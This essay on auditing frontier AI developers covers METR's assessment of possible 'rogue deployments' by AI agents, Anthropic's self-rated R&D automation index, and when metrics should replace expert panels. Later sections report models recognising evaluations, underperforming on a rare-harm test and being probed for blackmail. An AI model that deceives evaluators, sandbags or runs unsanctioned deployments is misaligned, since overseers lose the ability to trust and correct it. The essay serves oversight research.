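In May 2026, METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which wasn't a response to any developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and supervised them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources.

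METR organised the evidence by asking whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly could have started small ones but couldn't have made them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. The report assesses companies rather than a particular release, so it covers models that the public may never use, which evidence from public deployment had missed.

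METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved what private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had in its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

In another respect, the arrangement was weaker because any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its private information. If METR had abandoned a review of Anthropic's report, people would have known that a review was missing, but nobody outside this project would have known if a fifth company had joined and left, or if one of the four had nearly left. When companies can leave without anyone knowing, the report tends to cover those that expect to look acceptable.

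METR was unusually open about the pressures on it. It depends on good relations with the companies, and says this affected both the silent exit and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR had already said that it stood behind its conclusions despite these limits, and had called for clearer disclosure standards in future. Both points are fair, but the lack of comparisons is a serious loss for a scorecard, because a panel can't use the report to score one developer above another.

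### A twofold acceleration

Anthropic kept changing its evidence about automated research as its models improved. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and their median estimate was a roughly fourfold increase in output. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 made a simpler argument, that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. This argument holds only if the earlier judgement about the stronger model was right.

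In August, Anthropic published a new risk report covering events up to 15 July. The company now compared the pace of AI progress with a standard in its safety framework, which was whether automation had doubled the earlier pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

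This standard answers METR's objection that research could accelerate dangerously before AI automates all of it. It is also compatible with the staff poll. By the formula above, a fourfold gain doubles the overall speed if it applies to two-thirds of the work, and multiplies it by 1.8 if it applies to 60%. Another possible explanation is that the staff overestimated their gains. An auditor needs to know which explanation is right because it affects how much research would speed up as AI does more of the work. If AI's share grows from 60% to 80%, the overall factor rises from 1.8 to 2.5 with a fourfold gain, but only from 1.4 to 1.7 with a twofold gain.

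To judge whether progress is "twice as fast", somebody has to decide what would have happened without AI. Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. thezvi reports that Claude Mythos came out several months ahead of the trend, and that Anthropic didn't think AI assistance had caused the jump. Anthropic may be right, since a bigger training run can also cause a jump. But its judgement about the cause kept the measured acceleration from counting towards the standard.

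Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The real gap may be smaller, because the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably, which lowers that model's score. Anthropic suggested that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

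This improves on a survey with no answer below 50%. METR argued in March that it was still feasible to build tests that put an upper limit on what models could do, and CoBench is a step in that direction. But like the 0.6 line in February, the 85% line is a judgement, and nobody knows what Anthropic will do when a model crosses it. thezvi expects the company to change a threshold or find a reason to disregard it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

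The question had also changed to one that was easier to answer reassuringly. In February, Anthropic asked whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher. The August claim, as thezvi quotes it, is that AI can't "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". The new claim is closer to the danger, because replacing one junior employee wouldn't transform the world. But the old question gave earlier warning, and thezvi says a substantial number of engineers were starting to think AI might replace junior staff within months. An auditor should keep asking the old question alongside the new one.

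Anthropic responds that the doubling is itself an early warning. The danger it fears most is a self-reinforcing acceleration, equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Compared with that, a doubling is a cautious point at which to start worrying. But it is cautious only if someone detects the doubling in time, and a change in a trend can take several models to become clear. METR had asked for earlier signs, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to research.

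Some of the August evidence was thin. The estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview. thezvi was grateful for how much Anthropic disclosed but criticised the lack of an outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but hadn't. Anthropic did raise its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi thought "medium" might be more accurate.

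### The index that Claude helped to score

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

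Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. The 26% is therefore at best a share of scored judgements. Two raters could read the same messages and disagree about whether an engineer was directing Claude closely or only supervising it. Because Claude was rating its own contribution, a tendency to give itself too much or too little credit would affect the whole index.

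Rating errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 could noticeably inflate the AL4 share. Suppose 90% of the work is at one of those two levels, and raters wrongly move one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4. The true AL4 share would then be about 19%, not 26%. The February index provides a partial check. If half the work was already at AL3 in February, the same error rate would have put about 5% at AL4, but the index showed less than 1%. Publishing the full February distribution would let outsiders do this calculation properly. It wouldn't rule out a change in the records themselves, for instance if staff now let agents write up more of the work.

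The index also depends on what counts as a unit of work. If the index counts tasks, and agents take on 50 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done for every 100 existing tasks, Claude's share rises from 26% to 51% without replacing any human work.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures are better evidence of who does the work than of how fast it goes. Claude could lead more tasks without shortening the company's wait for computers to finish its experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the extent of automation and its effects on progress and on people's ability to oversee the research. One of their measures is capital's share of research spending, which outsiders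 could check against financial accounts instead of relying on a model's interpretation of Slack messages.

Even so, the index gives outsiders new information. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company thinks others could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

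That validation could be simple. Two outside experts could each rate the same few hundred records without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often they agreed with each other and with Claude, especially on whether a record was AL3 or AL4. A model from another company could rate the same sample to test whether Claude favours itself. The records are confidential, so embedded evaluators would be the obvious people to do the validation.

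## Deciding when an indicator should replace the panel

If outside experts confirmed Claude's ratings of who does Anthropic's research, an auditor could rely on the published percentage instead of asking a panel. That would save time and money, and the result wouldn't depend on which experts were available. But cost alone is a poor reason to switch, because a bad indicator can be wrong in the same direction every time, and developers can learn which direction that is.

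### Six conditions

An indicator should meet six conditions before it replaces a panel's score. Failing some of them rules out replacement, while failing others only limits how much the indicator can replace.

| Condition | If the indicator fails it |
|---|---|
| Different teams get nearly the same value | No replacement |
| Values agree with outcomes, or with a reliable panel, over several audits | No replacement |
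| Developers can't cheaply improve the value without making anything safer | No replacement |
| The scale has room for better and worse cases | Replace the panel only where the scale still separates cases |
| The indicator covers the whole criterion | Replace the panel only on the part it covers |
| The pass mark comes from an estimate of risk | Report the value, and let the panel decide whether it is good enough |

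If an indicator's values aren't repeatable, a developer's score depends on who measured it. Even a count of days can have this problem. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists testing periods that companies and testers have published. The list was compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days, but an auditor who read OpenAI's figure as calendar days would record a period six days shorter than METR's.

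An indicator has to agree with the panel over several audits before replacing it, because developers often fall into a strong group and a weak one, and almost any indicator that separates the groups will look accurate in a single audit. In the AI Safety Index, for example, five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the same five got the highest overall scores. A yes-or-no indicator for answering the survey would have a correlation of 0.78 with the panel's scores, but nobody would let it replace the panel. Some of that correlation is built in, because the answers gave reviewers more evidence and answering was itself one of the 37 items.

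The indicator would also be easy to game, since any company could pass by filling in a form. By Goodhart's law, its error is likely to grow once developers earn points for it, so the auditor can't work around the error as a fixed flaw. The indicator can still give a panel background information, as long as no developer gets credit for it. Keeping test questions secret makes gaming harder, but then only teams that have agreed to secrecy can repeat the measurement.

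It is a less serious problem when the strongest models score near an indicator's maximum. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of its attempts at 35 hacking challenges, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had reached the top of nearly all such tests. These tests can't rank the strongest models, but they can still show that a small model solves very little. The auditor could use them for weaker models and send the stronger ones to the panel.

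An indicator is also partly useful when it covers just part of a criterion. The share of forbidden requests that a filter blocks doesn't show whether the company would notice one person trying 500 variations of the same request. The panel should separately score the company's ability to notice this. If the scorecard omits that score, readers will assume the filter's result covers the whole criterion.

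A pass mark derived from risk needs some arithmetic. Suppose a regulator will accept one serious incident per 100 years from people who get past a filter. If people make 2,000 serious attempts a year, and one in 10,000 of the successful attempts leads to an incident, the highest acceptable success rate $x$ satisfies

$$2{,}000 \times x \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.01,$$

so $x$ is 5%. If one in 1,000 successful attempts leads to an incident, the limit falls to 0.5%. Experts still have to estimate these inputs, and they may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But readers can see which estimate matters most and put in their own, which they couldn't do with a round number that somebody chose because it sounded strict.

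### Comparing the errors

An indicator may meet all six conditions and still be less accurate than the panel. One way to compare them is by mean squared error. If $\theta$ is the correct score and $X$ is the score that the panel or indicator gives, then

$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = \text{Var}(X) + (E[X]-\theta)^2.$$

The first term is the variance, which measures how much the score would move if someone repeated the audit. The second is the square of the bias, the distance between the average score and the correct one. Here is an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100:

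| | Standard deviation | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 12 | 3 | 144 + 9 = 153 |
| Indicator at first | 2 | 8 | 4 + 64 = 68 |
| Indicator after developers optimise for it | 2 | 15 | 4 + 225 = 229 |

At first the indicator should replace the panel. It has the larger bias, but the panel's scores vary so much that they are usually further from the truth. The panel should return once the indicator's bias exceeds about 12.2, where the two errors are equal. The indicator's standard deviation stays at 2 as its bias grows, so an auditor who checked only repeatability wouldn't notice the change.

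Whether hiring more experts is an alternative to switching to the indicator depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, a seven-member panel would have to grow to 18 members to get its mean squared error below 68. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, no number of experts would be enough, because the errors they share would keep the panel's mean squared error above 100.

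The auditor could also average the panel's score with the indicator's. If their random errors are independent and their biases point the same way, the average has a mean squared error of 67, so paying for the panel would add almost no accuracy. If the biases point in opposite directions, the error is 43, which might justify the expense. When the indicator's bias reaches 15, the average still has a lower error than the panel alone, 118 compared with 153. This advantage disappears at a bias of about 18.5, and developers have a reason to push the bias that far as long as the indicator counts toward their score.

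The comparison treats overrating and underrating as equally bad, which is wrong if overrating could let a dangerous model pass the audit. It also counts bias that the auditor could remove. If the indicator overrated every developer by 8 points, the auditor could subtract 8, leaving an error of only 4. A bias that differs between developers is much harder to correct, and gaming produces this kind of bias because some developers will try harder than others to game the indicator.

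To estimate the variances, several teams can repeat the measurement on the same case, and separate panels can score the same files. The spread of scores within one panel isn't enough, because it leaves out the errors its members share.

Bias is harder to estimate because doing so requires something close to the correct score. One option is to investigate a few cases much more deeply, with the access of an AAL-3 audit. If the investigators are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the indicator's, the average squared difference between their scores and the indicator's is the sum of the two mean squared errors. For example, if that difference is 104 and the investigators' mean squared error is 36, the indicator's is 68. This method fails if the developer has withheld the same records from everyone, because the investigators will then share the indicator's mistake.

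Comparing the indicator with the panel takes less work but doesn't show how biased either one is. In the example, the indicator scores 5 points higher than the panel on average. The indicator's bias could be 8 points and the panel's 3, but they could also be 5 and 0, or 0 and −5. With only ten developers, the estimate of the gap would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. An estimate made before developers could earn points from the indicator is also a poor guide to its bias afterwards.

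### Counting days of access

The criterion on outside testers' access has an obvious candidate for an indicator, the number of days they had the model. These are some of the periods that miclchen lists:

| Model | Tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
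| Claude Opus 4.6 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First version 12 days before release, length of access not published |

Many companies publish no duration, so the list may not be typical. But the periods are short compared with the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Access to GPT-5 began 20 weekdays before release, but METR's work took about 15 of them.

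The number of days testers get clearly matters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The fall in the AI Security Institute's testing time between two Claude models, from 8 days to 3 working days, is therefore a bad sign. The size of the fall depends on whether the 8 days were calendar days or working days. They began on Thursday 13 November 2025, so if they were calendar days, they included 6 working days and the time halved.

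The count is a much worse guide to what testers could find out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes conclusions from both outside groups. The AI Security Institute spent three days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of it. The institute cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and no other routes to harm, and that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. When asked which of two conversations was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time.

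Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and the model went on sale on 5 February. The first version arrived 12 days before the release, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that this might be a test. Apollo judged that learning more would take substantial further experiments and declined to give any formal assessment. Counted in calendar days, Apollo had more access than the institute, but only the institute reached a finding.

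The count also doesn't measure the depth of access. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that their longest period of continuous outside testing was more than two weeks and at most three. The deepest access OpenAI gave testers included a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, while the deepest Google DeepMind gave was a model with its safety filters off. On the anchored scale for safeguards, OpenAI's access scores a 4 and Google DeepMind's probably a 3. The survey has separate questions about the longest and the deepest access, so the testers who got the less restricted model may have had it for only a few days.

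Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, with a minimum of 20 business days for each of the lower two. At the second level, testers can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers. Those probabilities let them reach firm results from fewer samples, so they can learn more in a day at the second level than at the first.

The three parts of the access criterion therefore need different treatment:

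| Part | What to count or check | What to leave to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Which filters were off, and how often the model still refused | Unusual cases only |
| Version | Whether the tested and released versions have the same identifier | Whether later changes were likely to affect the results |
| Time | Working days on which testers could use the model | Whether they had enough time for their plan and for surprises |

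A checklist could replace the panel for most of the safeguards score, since most of the facts its anchors describe are in the access log. The refusal count is necessary because a model's label can be wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that two versions built to be helpful with everything still refused at high rates on a test about evading DNA screening, whereas earlier versions had refused less than 10% of the time. If testers had received one of those two versions, a log entry reading "refusals removed" would have led to an incorrect score of 4.

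The panel should keep deciding the whole score for time, but the number of working days can serve as a warning. If testers had fewer than 20, the developer should have to explain why, and the panel should read the explanation, since a minor update to an old model might justify a shorter period. A developer that gives 20 days should get no credit for the number alone, because testers may have spent half of them waiting for a working login. Similarly, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation described a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 that included "at least 2–3 days" of attacking the model.

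### The handover

Before an auditor replaces the panel's safeguards score with the checklist's, it should use both in two or three audits, with the experts recording their scores before they see the checklist's. At least one of these audits should take place after developers know that the checklist will count. Otherwise the auditor will have tested the checklist only while nobody had a reason to game it.

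After the handover, experts still need to be able to overrule the checklist, but only on the basis of a fact that it leaves out and a second expert can verify, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. For instance, the log may show every filter off while the testers' records show an unlisted filter still blocking answers. The expert records the fact and the corrected score, and the auditor publishes both. If experts overrule more than about one score in ten, the checklist probably has a gap, and the auditor should fix it and restart the parallel run.

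The panel should also continue to review a sample of cases in full, without seeing the checklist's scores. If a fifth of those scores are seriously wrong, a random sample of five cases has a 67% chance of including at least one bad score, and a sample of ten has an 89% chance. The auditor can add some cases that only just passed, because gaming is most useful near the pass mark. Regular reviews also keep the experts in practice, in case they have to take over again.

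An indicator also needs an expiry date. Otherwise, a failing indicator can stay in use simply because nobody has the job of questioning it. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The same rule suits the indicators behind the findings. After a year, say, the panel would resume scoring unless someone had shown that the indicator still worked.

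Some events should bring the panel back sooner, and the auditor should name them in advance:

- The full reviews and the indicator differ by more than an agreed margin.
- Developers' values bunch at the top of the scale or just above the pass mark.
- Models often recognise the test.
- A developer releases a kind of system that the procedure doesn't cover.
- A serious incident occurs at a developer with a good score.

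Anthropic has already demoted an indicator for one of these reasons. It had used staged situations to see whether a model would, for instance, blackmail someone to reach a goal. Claude Opus 4.5 said so often that it might be in a test that Anthropic stopped treating the results as its main evidence on this risk. It still published them as a case study, which is a sensible way to retire an indicator because later readers can see what changed.

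Sometimes an indicator fails and no replacement is ready. Another of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model could do something harmful so rarely that testers would miss it. Claude Opus 4.6 performed so far below its apparent ability on this test that Anthropic lost confidence in the results, and the company had no alternative test. An auditor who had dismissed the panel in favour of this test would have had no reliable score.

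Indicators are most useful for things that change faster than a panel can meet. If an auditor had to wait for the next panel, a filter that someone switched off could stay off for months. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of a model's behaviour and settings, periodic full assessments of slower-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

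### Whether developers' thresholds should be numbers

Companies face a similar choice in their safety frameworks, which set thresholds at which they must add safeguards or stop. People disagree about whether these thresholds should be numerical.

The Future of Life Institute recommends in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and makes similar recommendations to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that with qualitative thresholds, the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer then decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, often shortly before a launch in which it has a strong commercial interest.

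A scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's criteria, shows how rare numerical thresholds are. It scores thresholds in words and in numbers separately:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of danger, in words | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Level of danger, in numbers | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Security required, in words | 75% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
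| Security required, in numbers | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Safeguards required for release, in words | 75% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Safeguards required for release, in numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate scores show a pattern in the last row that a combined score would hide. All five companies at least partly describe how good their safeguards must be before a release, but none gives a number that outsiders could check.

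Separate scores also let readers check the sheet's arithmetic. The two criteria on the level of danger each carry 45% of the weight, and a third, on changes in the outside world, carries 10%. xAI scored zero on the third, so its combined score should be 56%, but the sheet gives 33%. Anthropic's should be 63%, not 51%. A fixed formula removes some disagreements, but someone still has to check that it was applied correctly.

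xAI's result is awkward for supporters of numbers. It has the highest score for numerical danger thresholds, and the sheet also gives it 50% for stating in numbers how much risk it will accept, where the other four get zero. (In Stelling and colleagues' study, xAI had scored zero on this too.) But the Index's reviewers gave its safety framework a D because nothing connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anthropic, with vaguer thresholds, got a B-. A number has little value if nothing happens when a model exceeds it. The same is true of a threshold in words, though, so this is an argument for adding consequences and not for removing numbers.

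Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", since an auditor with a list of numbers to verify may stop looking for dangers that aren't on it. This is a serious risk, especially under a law that requires annual audits and rewards the cheapest firm that can sign one. They still want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, but also to choose their own metrics and adjust the scope when something unexpected turns up. A numerical threshold fits that approach as long as auditors keep investigating after it is met.

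A harder objection is that many thresholds would be premature. Nobody knows what score on a hacking test corresponds to a given chance of disaster, so a number chosen today would be partly a guess. If the threshold is too high, people will be falsely reassured about models that score below it. If it is too low, the developer will cross it without any harm, and people will take the next threshold less seriously.

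The best reply is that companies release models anyway. Without a number, somebody still decides how much danger is acceptable, but in private and after seeing the results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complains that when this model reached the top of Anthropic's tests, the company acknowledged the confusion and basically went ahead "on the basis of vibes". thezvi argues that if a model passes every test for a property, people should either presume it has the property or admit they needed better tests. That is slightly too strict, because the best available test can still prove little, and Anthropic did offer other evidence. But the developer should have to make that case before release, to someone who can disagree.

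A provisional threshold can trigger a panel review without deciding its outcome. If a measurement crossed the threshold, the developer would have to pause the release until an outside panel had reviewed the evidence. A threshold set too low would cause an unnecessary review and some delay. If it were too high, the panel's sample of full reviews would offer some protection, though less than a correct threshold would. Once several audits had shown how the measurement relates to actual risk, the auditor could use the threshold to decide clear cases and keep the panel for those near the line.
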